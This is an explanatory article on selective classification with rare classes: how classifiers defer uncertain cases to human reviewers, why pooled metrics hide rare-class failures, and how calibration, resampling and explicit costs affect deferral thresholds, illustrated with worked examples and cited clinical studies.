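# Deferring uncertain cases to humans when some classes are rare

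## How classifiers abstain, and how a good average can hide failures on rare classes

In selective classification, a machine-learning classifier decides some cases and leaves the rest to someone else, usually a person. Researchers also call it selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s, and it is appealing wherever most cases are routine and mistakes are serious. In cervical screening, for example, the great majority of slides are negative, and a specialist's time is most useful on the few that are not. A model that cleared the obvious negatives and sent the doubtful slides to the specialist would save much of that time.

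In cervical screening, fraud detection and the inspection of machine parts, the class that matters most is small, which complicates the plan to defer uncertain cases to humans. A rare class here means a label that few cases carry and that is harmful to miss. Its prevalence is the share of all cases that belong to it. Most of the figures engineers use to judge a selective classifier are averages over all cases, so performance on a class that makes up one case in a hundred barely affects them.

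### How a model defers a case

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv described a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor f assigns a label to every case, and the selection function g returns 1 if the system accepts that label and 0 if it does not. When g returns 0, the model abstains, and the system defers the case by sending it to a human reviewer.

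In practice, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. According to a survey by Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, the usual score is the highest probability that the model gives to any class. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts a scan that the model labels healthy with probability 0.97 and defers one that it labels healthy with probability 0.8.

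The acceptance rate is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective error is the share of these accepted cases that it gets wrong. Papers on selective prediction call the acceptance rate coverage. But in conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of candidate labels instead of a single label, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, either over all cases (marginal coverage) or within one class (class-conditional coverage).

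A higher threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if the confidence score is good, lowers the selective error too. The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off. To draw it, an engineer sorts the test cases from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and records the error rate among those accepted so far. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average selective error over all acceptance rates, which is the error to expect if the acceptance rate were picked at random. Clinics don't pick the rate at random, but the area is convenient for comparing methods.

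### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 cases, of which 100 belong to the rare class. If it defers none, it misclassifies 50 common cases and 30 rare ones, so its accuracy is 99.2%. Labelling every case common would give 99.0% accuracy. The operator then sets a threshold that defers the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores.

| | Common class | Rare class | All |
|---|---|---|---|
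| Cases | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Deferred, model had it right | 895 | 50 | 945 |
| Deferred, model had it wrong | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Accepted, right | 8,955 | 20 | 8,975 |
| Accepted, wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Accuracy on the 9,000 accepted cases rises to 99.72%. The deferral rule works very well by the usual standard, since the model was wrong on 5.5% of the deferred cases and only 0.28% of the accepted ones. Within the rare class, however, the rule deferred correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Reviewers received 50 of the 70 rare cases that the model had right and only 10 of the 30 that it had wrong. The model gets 20 of the remaining 40 wrong, so its accuracy falls from 70% on all rare cases to 50% on the accepted ones.

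This can happen without any unusual fault. A model trained on few rare cases may identify one with a probability of only 0.6, say, and the low score triggers a deferral. But when a rare case closely resembles the common ones, the model gives it the common label with a probability of 0.99, so the case isn't deferred.

Real data can show a similar split. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) tests a model that predicts which chemical compounds cross from the blood into the brain. Predictions were accepted when a conformal method narrowed the answer to one label. Across all compounds, 95% of predictions were accepted, and 89.7% of those were correct. For compounds that do not cross, the minority class, 84% were accepted, and only 58.4% of those were correct. Accuracy was 31 points lower for the minority class than overall, even though that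 class made up 23% of the data and was far from rare.

### Two error rates for the rare class

Whether deferral helped or harmed the rare class in the example depends on the denominator. Selective error on a class is the share that the model gets wrong among the cases of that class which it decides itself. It rose from 30% (30 of 100) to 50% (20 of 40). The automated miss rate sets the same errors against all the rare cases, deferred ones included: it is the share that the model decides itself and gets wrong. It fell from 30% (30 of 100) to 20% (20 of 100). One identity connects the two:

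automated miss rate = acceptance rate on the class × selective error on the class

After deferral, the figure is 40% × 50% = 20%. For the minority compounds in the blood-brain data, it is 84% × 41.6%, or about 35%.

Selective error is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust the model's unreviewed decisions on rare cases. It also shows whether the confidence score separates errors from correct answers within the class. In the example, the score did worse than chance. Deferring 60 rare cases at random would have left an average of 12 errors among the other 40, whereas deferring by confidence score left 20.

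The automated miss rate measures how many rare cases are missed without a person ever looking at them. Deferral reduced it by more than random deferral across all 10,000 cases would have, since that would have deferred about 10 rare cases and left 27 misses. The confidence score did better because it sent 60% of rare cases to review, against 9.5% of common ones, even though it chose badly among the rare ones.

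Either figure can mislead on its own. Raising the threshold never increases the automated miss rate, because deferral can only remove errors from the model's decisions. A system that deferred every rare case would have an automated miss rate of zero without having identified any of them. Selective error doesn't show how many cases the model decided, so a rate of 50% could mean 20 errors in 40 cases or one error in two.

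Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, drew the same distinction for all classes together. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, and what they call generalized risk is the probability that a case is both accepted and wrong. They recommend selective risk for telling a patient how reliable an accepted prediction is, and generalized risk for comparing whole systems before anyone knows which cases will go to review. Over all 10,000 cases in the example, the two are 0.28% and 0.25%, close enough that one could be mistaken for the other. The difference becomes large only in a class that the model often defers.

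*High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026), on software that traces malicious code to the groups behind it, counts every abstention as a miss when computing recall, the share of a class that the model labels correctly. Counted this way, recall on the rare class in the example drops from 70% to 20%, because the model correctly labels only 20 of the 100 rare cases without human help. A reader could therefore see the same 100 cases described as "50% wrong", "20% missed" or "80% not found".

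Outcomes for patients or customers also depend on how reviewers handle the 60 deferred rare cases. If reviewers miss a fraction r of them, the whole system misses 20 + 60r rare cases. The model alone would miss 30, including 10 of the 60 deferred. Perfect reviewers reduce the total to 20. Reviewers who miss 10 leave it at 30, no better than the model alone, and reviewers who miss half raise it to 50. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that people whose cases a model abstains on may also get a late decision, or none. Technical analyses of abstention usually leave out reviewer errors and delays. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which divides a selective classifier's shortfall into measurable sources, acknowledges that its framework has no control over how people handle deferred cases.

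### Why pooled figures follow the common class

Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by the number of cases in each class. With 99 common cases for every rare one, a gain of 0.1 percentage points on the common class offsets a loss of 9.9 points on the rare class. Deferral can reduce the rare class's weight further. In the example, rare cases are 1% of all cases but only 0.44% of the accepted ones. If the model got all 40 accepted rare cases wrong, accuracy on accepted cases would still be 99.5%, higher than the 99.2% before deferral.

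Ordinary error falls from 0.8% before deferral to 0.28% on the accepted cases. But balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class regardless of class size, rises from 15.3% to 25.0%.

The risk-coverage area can hide failures on rare classes, as accuracy can, because every point on the curve is a pooled error rate. A model that let through 25 errors on common cases and none on rare ones would sit at the same point as the model in the example, which lets through 20 rare misses. Albzour and Lam (2026) saw a version of this problem in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, a study of 917 images of cervical cells that compared a single network with the average of two. The average cut the area from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and could accept 72.8% of images before its first error, against 18.3% for the single network. With no deferral, however,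 it missed 14 abnormal images where the single network missed 10, and it made fewer total errors only because it raised fewer false alarms.

Most images in that collection are abnormal, the reverse of a screening clinic, and the 14 misses were counted with the model deciding every case. The averaged model had no misses at acceptance rates below 72.8%. Still, the study shows that a better area can accompany more of the serious errors because, as Albzour and Lam point out, the area weights all errors equally.

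The area under the curve weights errors equally across classes, but not across confidence levels. An error raises the risk at every point on the curve from where the model accepts it onward, and raises it most when few cases have been accepted. Among 10,000 cases, an error in the tenth most confident position adds about ten times as much to the area as an error in the 5,000th. A batch of rare cases missed at very high confidence would therefore noticeably increase the area, but so would a batch of mislabelled common cases. When Traub and colleagues examined the confident errors that inflated the area on a standard image benchmark, they found ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures. Their alternative, which averages generalized risk, reduces the ten-to-one ratio to two to one. On five of six datasets, it changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest.

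Averaging generalized risk still pools the classes unless the user also changes what counts as an error. Both Traub and colleagues and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) call for measures that let users make that change, because plain accuracy works poorly when classes are unequal.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of cancer should have it. The common summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Because most cases are common ones, they dominate this average. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) describes an extreme case, a model that predicts the overall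 class distribution for every input and is therefore almost perfectly calibrated. In the example, such a model would give each of the 10,000 cases a 1% chance of being rare. It would find none of the rare cases, and a deferral rule could not use its identical scores to choose which cases to send to a human.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, examined models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. For MedFuse, which combines health records with chest X-rays, calibration error averaged 2.1% over the conditions. The average was 49% when computed only on patients who had the condition, and 9% when computed only on those who did not. Upper respiratory disease outside the main categories had the lowest overall error of the 25 conditions (0.7%) but the highest error among patients who had the condition (92%).

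Those separate figures make the model's calibration look worse than it is, because they group patients by true diagnosis. Even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly on that test. If it correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them will have the disease, and for those 30 the gap between prediction and outcome is 70 points. The 49% is therefore not calibration error in the strict sense, but it does indicate that the model gave low probabilities to many patients who had the conditions, which the 2.1% figure does not reveal.

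Another common summary is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that predictions about rare events have little effect on the score, so it can favour naive systems. The model that predicts 1% for everyone scores 0.0099, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Wallace and Dahabreh, as summarised in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), found that models underestimate minority-class probabilities even when overall calibration looks good, and proposed computing the score separately for each class. Separate scores help only if both are reported, because, as *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) notes, a model that gives every case a probability of 1 gets a perfect score on the minority class.

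### What to report for each class

A useful report gives counts and rates for each class at the threshold the operator plans to use. For the example, it would look like this:

| At the chosen threshold | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,900 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 90.5% | 40% |
| Selective error | 0.06% | 50% |
| Decided by the model and wrong, share of whole class | 0.05% | 20% |
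| Decided by the model and right, share of whole class | 90.5% | 20% |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 940 | 60 |

The reviewers' error rate on the deferred cases of each class should be reported beside these rows, because the final number of missed cases depends on it. If the threshold may change later, a risk-coverage curve for each class is more useful than a single area under the curve for all classes.

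*Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines a calibration error for a single class. It treats that class as positive and all others as negative, groups cases into bins by predicted probability, and compares the predicted and observed frequencies in each bin. Grouping by prediction avoids the flaw in grouping by true diagnosis. But when the class is rare, nearly all cases fall in the bins close to zero and dominate the average. A report should therefore separately show each bin where the model gives the rare class a substantial probability, along with the number of cases in it.

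Some researchers already report selective error this way. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Among accepted photographs that showed disease needing treatment, they measured the share that the model had graded as safe. With one model and a fixed acceptance rate of 80%, that share ranged from 30.2% to 43.9% across ten rules for choosing which photographs to defer. The model's accuracy before deferral was 80% under all ten rules.

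### Five views and three questions of fact

People who design or study these systems disagree about how to route cases when results for individual classes differ from the average. Some think calibrated probabilities and explicit costs are enough. Chow's rule, for example, defers a case when its highest class probability falls below a threshold set by the cost of deferral. Others would train and judge the system on balanced error, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. A stricter proposal requires the system to meet a separate error limit for each class. Advocates of learning to defer would send each case to whichever of the model and the reviewer is more likely to be right. Sceptics doubt that human review is a safe default, since reviewers also make errors and often misjudge when to rely on a machine.

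Much of this disagreement depends on facts that researchers can check. One is whether low confidence picks out the errors on rare classes, given that Jones and colleagues at the Stanford AI Lab found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Others are whether there are enough rare examples to set a threshold and whether reviewers have enough time to handle the deferred cases. Researchers can also check whether hospitals, banks and factories that defer cases find more of the rare ones than they would have otherwise.

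## The case for calibrated probabilities and explicit costs

Decision theory treats rare classes like any other class. For each case, the system estimates the probability that it belongs to the rare class. The operator assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and to a human review, and the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If the probabilities are right and the costs are stated, no other rule using the same information has a lower expected cost. Rarity needs no separate adjustment because the probability already reflects it. For example, if one person in a thousand in a population has cancer, the estimate for a scan from that population starts at one in a thousand, and the evidence in the scan raises or lowers it.

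### Chow's rule

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) gave a weight to each possible outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight.

In the simplest version, an error costs 1, a deferral costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. If the model accepts its most probable label, its chance of error, and therefore its expected cost, is 1 minus the probability of that label. Accepting has a lower expected cost than deferring when this value is below c, so the system should defer whenever the highest class probability is below 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. A confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore means that a deferral costs a tenth as much as an error. With two classes, the rule defers only if c is below 0.5, since the higher probability is never less than 0.5.

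*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result on the trade-off between errors and deferrals. Cases at the threshold have an error probability of c. Deferring another 100 borderline cases therefore prevents about 30 errors when c is 0.3, but only about five when c is 0.05. As the threshold is lowered to defer more cases, each additional deferral prevents fewer errors.

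### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Chow's simple version treats all errors alike, which is wrong for cancer or fraud. Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the rare class, and let C_FN, C_FP and C_rev be the costs of a missed rare case, a false alarm and one human review. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. The three actions have these expected costs:

- deciding "negative": p × C_FN
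- deciding "positive": (1 − p) × C_FP
- deferring: C_rev

Labeling a case negative has a lower expected cost than deferring it when p is below C_rev/C_FN. Labeling it positive has a lower expected cost than deferring it when p is above 1 − C_rev/C_FP. The system defers when p is between those two values. This deferral band exists only if C_rev is less than C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP), which is the highest expected cost the model can incur when it chooses the better of its two labels. If a review costs more than that, deferring never lowers the expected cost, and the system needs only one threshold, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). This threshold follows from the analysis of decisions without a reviewer in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

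Suppose a missed case costs 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. Because the review cost is below 100/101, there is a band of probabilities where review has the lowest expected cost, and it runs from 0.005 to 0.5. The table compares deferring cases in this band with using a 90% confidence threshold.

| Probability of rare class | Cost of "negative" | Cost of "positive" | Cost of review | Cheapest action | 90% confidence threshold |
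|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.5 | Decide "negative" | Decide "negative" |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Defer | Decide "negative" |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Decide "positive" | Defer |

The case with probability 0.02 goes to a person although the model is 98% sure that it is negative. Among 100 such cases, two are rare on average. Clearing all 100 costs 200, while reviewing them costs 50. A 90% confidence threshold would clear them all. It would also send cases with a probability of 0.7 to review, although raising the alarm without review costs less. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would correct the lower limit for review but add unnecessary reviews at the upper end, since the system would then defer every case with a probability between 0.5 and 0.995.

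At these costs, a 1% chance of the rare class is enough to send a case to review. The confident misses described earlier, where the model gave a rare case the common label with a probability of 0.99, would therefore be reviewed. The uninformative model that gives every case a 1% chance would send all 10,000 cases to review, and its operator, who would have to pay for those reviews, could see at once that the model was useless.

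Costs can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses it $20 by annoying the customer if it was not. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A single threshold for the whole fraud class would not account for this difference.

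The calculation can include reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer misses 20% of rare cases, deferral costs 0.5 + 20p, ignoring the reviewer's false alarms. Clearing a case costs 100p, which is lower when p is below 0.5/80, or 0.00625. The lower edge of the deferral range therefore rises from 0.005 to 0.00625, and the system sends slightly fewer low-risk cases to review.

The upper edge moves much further, from 0.5 to about 0.024. For a patient with a 10% risk, review now costs 2.5 on average, mostly from cancers that the reviewer would miss, while raising the alarm costs 0.9. If an alarm leads to a cheap follow-up test, sending that patient straight to the test makes sense. The case with probability 0.02 still goes to the reviewer, but only narrowly, because review costs 0.90 and an alarm costs 0.98. A reviewer's accuracy also varies from case to case, and learning-to-defer methods try to model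 this variation.

### Why small probabilities must be right

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision under Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls. If the upper threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule can therefore be optimal without exact knowledge of the probabilities, although *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that it needs such knowledge and that nobody has it in practice. In the running example, the probabilities need to be accurate around 0.005 and 0.5 and can be rough elsewhere.

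Probabilities around 0.005 are hard to estimate accurately, and their accuracy is hard to check with the usual summary metrics. Suppose a model gives 8,000 of 10,000 cases a probability of 0.002, but 0.8% of them are actually rare. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 2,000, its expected calibration error is 0.48 percentage points, which most engineers would consider excellent. But the system clears all 8,000 cases and misses 64 rare ones, rather than the 16 its probabilities imply. Those misses cost 6,400, whereas reviewing all 8,000 cases would have cost 4,000.

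With more than two classes, some calibration measures omit the probability that matters for deferral. Top-label calibration error, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) adopts, evaluates only the model's highest probability. Suppose a model gives a skin lesion a 90% probability of being a mole, 8% a wart and 2% a melanoma. Top-label calibration concerns the 90%, but the decision to defer depends on the 2%. Only class-wise calibration, the single-class check described earlier, covers that figure. Even then, an engineer should directly examine the cases near and below the lower edge, and compare the number of rare cases found there with the number expected from the model's probabilities.

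### Recalibrating a model

Engineers usually correct probabilities after training, using labelled cases that they held back. Three methods are common.

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single number, T, before the model converts them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by T, so a T of 1.5 raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.01, enough to move a case from automatic clearance to review. The choice of T therefore affects how a large share of cases are handled, but engineers fit it mostly on common ones. Temperature scaling also leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a model that overestimates the rare class across the board.

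Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. One stretches or compresses the log-odds, as temperature does, and the other shifts them all up or down, so the method can correct a general overestimate. Isotonic regression fits any step function that never decreases. It can follow an odd pattern of errors but needs more data. If a group of 400 held-back cases has a true rate of 0.5%, it contains two rare cases on average and none about 13% of the time. When it contains none, isotonic regression can set the group's probability to zero, and the system will clear similar cases however heavily it weights a miss.

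*Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* created different degrees of imbalance by removing diseased images from a balanced collection, and found that different calibration methods worked best on different datasets.

### How resampling distorts probabilities

Many engineers respond to a rare class by changing the training data. They may discard common cases (random undersampling), duplicate rare ones (random oversampling) or create artificial rare cases. SMOTE, the best-known way to create them, places new points between a rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours. Engineers usually continue until the two classes are the same size. The model then learns from data in which half the cases belong to the rare class, and its probabilities are right for those proportions. Reweighting can have the same effect, since counting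 each rare case 99 times in the training loss is equivalent to including 99 copies of it.

For undersampling and oversampling, a formula can undo the damage. Elkan proved how a probability should change when the prevalence changes from b to b′ and the cases within each class stay the same. The result is easiest to use with odds, p/(1 − p):

corrected odds = model's odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

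A model trained on balanced data might give a score of 0.9 to a case from a population where the rare class has a prevalence of 1%. The score corresponds to odds of 9. The prior odds are 1 in the balanced data and 1/99 in the population, so the corrected odds are 9/99, or about 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083. At the costs in the example, the uncorrected score would trigger an alarm and the corrected one a review.

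Without the correction, the system would raise an alarm whenever the true probability exceeded 1%, and it would send cases to people even when the true probability was as low as one in 20,000. An operator could move the thresholds instead of correcting the scores. A band from 0.005 to 0.5 in true probability becomes about 0.33 to 0.99 on the balanced model's scale.

The distortion appears in clinical data at about the size the formula predicts. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without resampling to equal class sizes. The table shows four of their results for undersampling. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The calibration intercept is the amount to add to the model's log-odds to make the average predicted risk match the observed rate, so a negative number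 means the predicted risks are too high on average. The last column is the intercept the prior-shift formula implies for a model trained on balanced data and otherwise calibrated.

| Task and prevalence | ROC AUC, original → undersampled | Brier score, original → undersampled | Intercept, original → undersampled | Intercept from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, 4.0% (XGBoost) | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.184 | −0.20 → −3.42 | −3.2 |
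| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% (logistic regression) | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.089 → 0.212 | 0.05 → −2.12 | −2.1 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, 4.6% (gradient boosting) | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.034 → 0.155 | −0.05 → −3.16 | −3.0 |
| Low blood glucose in intensive care, 1.8% (random forest) | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.016 → 0.118 | −2.73 → −3.66 | −4.0 |

Across all the datasets and three resampling methods, Andersen and colleagues found that resampling did not systematically improve ranking and raised the typical Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. Undersampling improved ranking on only one task, low blood glucose. Leaving the training data alone doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. On that task, the random forest trained on the original data had a calibration intercept of −2.73 and a calibration slope of 0.11 instead of the ideal 1, a sign that its predictions were far too extreme. An operator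 who applied a threshold of 0.005 to those scores would not get the decisions implied by the stated costs.

Moving the threshold usually gives the benefit that engineers seek from resampling. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted malignancy in 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. With a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression on the original data detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 gave similar results to resampling and keeping the threshold at 0.5. These approaches detected 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

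But the models trained on resampled data overestimated the risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated that, at referral thresholds of 0.3 and above, following these models would do more harm, through needless treatment, than treating nobody. In their simulations with a prevalence of 1%, the median calibration intercept after resampling was −4.5 or lower, compared with −4.6 from the formula. They also dispute the evidence behind the separate Brier scores for each class that Wallace and Dahabreh proposed. They argue that undersampling improves the score among rare cases simply because it pushes those cases' probabilities towards 1.

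### How far recalibration repairs the damage

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested recalibration with two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets. Average calibration error was 5.2 percentage points on the original data, 6.1 after SMOTE and 18.6 after random undersampling. Platt scaling reduced the error after SMOTE to 2.1, and isotonic regression reduced it to 2.5. Reweighting raised the error only to 5.8, a much weaker effect on these tree-based models than simple theory suggests.

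Liu found that the prior-shift formula does not correct the probabilities from models trained with SMOTE. The formula assumes that only the class frequencies change, but SMOTE's artificial points also change what the rare class looks like. Recalibration on held-back data doesn't need that assumption. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the results don't show whether SMOTE followed by Platt scaling is better than Platt scaling on a model trained on the original data. The ranking score also fell from 0.867 with SMOTE alone to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because Liu set aside 30% of the training cases to fit the curve.

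The most imbalanced dataset in the study had 34 positive cases among 2,417. Undersampling raised the calibration error on it from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a comparison model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few cases from the effect of changing the proportion of positives. SMOTE with isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.6 points, the best result on that dataset, but this average error is still larger than the 0.5% probability at which the system in the running example starts to defer.

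Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) found recalibration less effective in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 situations, with 2,000 datasets in each, and compared 30 combinations of resampling method and learning algorithm. Models trained on resampled data overestimated risk, and recalibration did not always make them as good as models trained on the original data. Their recalibration procedure shifted all the log-odds by the same amount, so it corrected the average risk but not probabilities that were too extreme. Platt scaling can also stretch or compress the log-odds, which may explain much of the difference from Liu's results.

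Carriero and colleagues' results at 2% prevalence without resampling are more troubling for the decision-theoretic view. In the main simulation, each training set had about 1,800 patients, of whom about 36 had the event. The average predicted risk was about right, but the calibration curves varied widely between simulated datasets. A team with only one such dataset could not know whether its model was well calibrated.

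In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 300 published applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set then has synthetic cases and an artificial prevalence, so it can't show whether a predicted probability of 0.005 is right for the population where the model will be used.

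### When the prevalence changes

A model that is well calibrated when a hospital buys it can be miscalibrated a year later. During an epidemic, for instance, the same symptoms are more likely to mean the disease. Researchers call it label shift when class proportions change but the cases within each class look the same.

The prior-shift formula applies here too. Suppose a model calibrated at a prevalence of 1% gives a patient a probability of 0.004, just below the lower threshold for review. In a clinic where the prevalence is 3%, the corrected probability is 0.012, and the patient goes to review. Only the probabilities change; the thresholds stay the same because the costs have not changed. An operator who doesn't know the new prevalence can estimate it from unlabelled cases, using a method published by Saerens and colleagues in 2002. The method corrects the probabilities using a guess at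 the prevalence, takes their average as a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, use calibrated probabilities to choose which cases to defer. Their method substitutes these probabilities for the unknown true labels to estimate how much deferring particular cases would improve a chosen performance measure, then defers those with the largest estimated gain.

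One of their tests used retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. It measured agreement with the correct grades using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more. Kappa was 0.810 with no deferral. When the system deferred 30% of the photographs, kappa rose to 0.892 with their method but fell to 0.752 when the system deferred those with the lowest confidence. Both versions used calibrated probabilities, so calibration alone was not enough, and the deferral rule also had to take account of which mistakes mattered.

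To simulate label shift, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a model on film reviews that were half positive and tested it on reviews that were one-third positive. They measured the share of positive reviews detected when the model correctly rejected 99% of the negative ones. With 30% of reviews deferred, this share was 70.7% when they corrected the probabilities for the new prevalence and 62.3% when they did not.

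An older method did almost as well at that level of deferral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate confidence threshold for each predicted class. With thresholds tuned on the old data and no correction, this method detected 0.698 of the positive reviews. At 15% deferral, it fell further behind, with 0.441 against 0.524. Both comparisons involve a mild shift between fairly common classes, so they are weak evidence about a disease whose prevalence rises from 1% to 3%.

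The formula also fails if the cases within a class change. A cancer centre sees more cancer than a screening clinic, and its patients also tend to have larger tumours. Multiplying the odds by a constant can't correct for the difference in tumour size, so the centre needs labelled cases of its own.

### Deferring when the probability itself is doubtful

*Calibrated Selective Classification* instead has the model abstain where its probabilities are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. An ordinary selective classifier might defer the case because the outcome is uncertain. But if the 30% is accurate, a doctor can use it to plan care, so the model should report it. The model should abstain if the true risk might be 5% or 60%.

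To find such cases, the method keeps the original model and trains another network to choose which predictions to accept. Training penalises this network for accepting groups of cases whose outcomes don't match their predicted probabilities. It also alters the training data in many ways, so that the network learns which kinds of input tend to make the model poorly calibrated. In tests on image classification and lung cancer risk, the method reduced calibration error, averaged over acceptance rates, by 18% to 25% compared with selection by confidence and similar scores.

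This kind of selection can supplement a cost rule but can't replace it. A reliable probability of 0.3 would pass the selector, but at the costs in the example, a reviewer should still see the scan. The selector is most useful for cases with predicted probabilities just below 0.005, where a wrong probability means that nobody looks at the scan. The method minimises an average over all accepted cases, so an engineer would still have to check that it works in that range.

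### Putting a price on a missed cancer

Many people object to the calculation because it requires putting a number on the harm of a missed cancer. Doctors, patients and insurers would choose different numbers, and some would refuse to choose one.

The standard reply is that every threshold implies relative costs for errors and reviews, whether or not anyone writes them down. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, a doctor who treats patients when their risk exceeds 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Similarly, a hospital that defers whenever confidence is below 90% clears patients with a risk of up to 10%. This treats a missed cancer as only ten times as costly as a review and no more costly than a false alarm, which few hospitals would defend if they saw it written down.

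Fixing the number of reviews doesn't avoid the problem. In 1957, Chow had already considered an alternative goal, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent, provided total cost rises with the number of deferrals and falls as performance improves. If reviewers can't handle every case in the band from 0.005 to 0.5, the operator can raise C_rev until the number of deferrals matches their capacity. Raising C_rev to 0.8, for example, narrows the band to between 0.008 and 0.2, and 0.8 is then the effective cost of each review given the staff shortage.

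The reply shows that we cannot avoid setting a cost, but not which cost is right. Decisions depend only on ratios of costs, though, and many cases come out the same under any plausible ratio. If people put the cost of a missed cancer at anywhere from 100 to 400 times that of a review, the lower edge lies between 0.0025 and 0.01. They all agree to clear every patient below 0.0025 and no one above 0.01, so they need to argue only about the patients in between.

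Elkan warns of a subtler mistake, measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But refusing a loan affects the bank's cash in the same way whoever the customer is, so both refusals should have the same cost. Similarly, the relevant cost of missing a cancer is the additional harm from finding it late, because some of the harm would have occurred anyway.

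A harder objection remains even when the probabilities are perfect and everyone accepts the costs. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 patients each have a true risk of 0.4%. The rule clears all 8,000 without review, because the expected misses cost 3,200 and reviewing these patients would cost 4,000. About 32 of them have cancer. If the whole group of 10,000 contains 100 cancers, the operator knows in advance that about a third of the cancers will get no human review. On the decision-theoretic view, an operator who finds this unacceptable has set the cost of a miss too low, and any figure above 125 would send all 8,000 patients to a reviewer.

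## The case for equalising error across classes

Some researchers would change the objective rather than adjust the costs. A system that minimises ordinary error will give up a lot of accuracy on a small class for a little more on a large one, so they would minimise balanced error, which counts every class equally. The deferral rule in the running example made the model worse by that measure.

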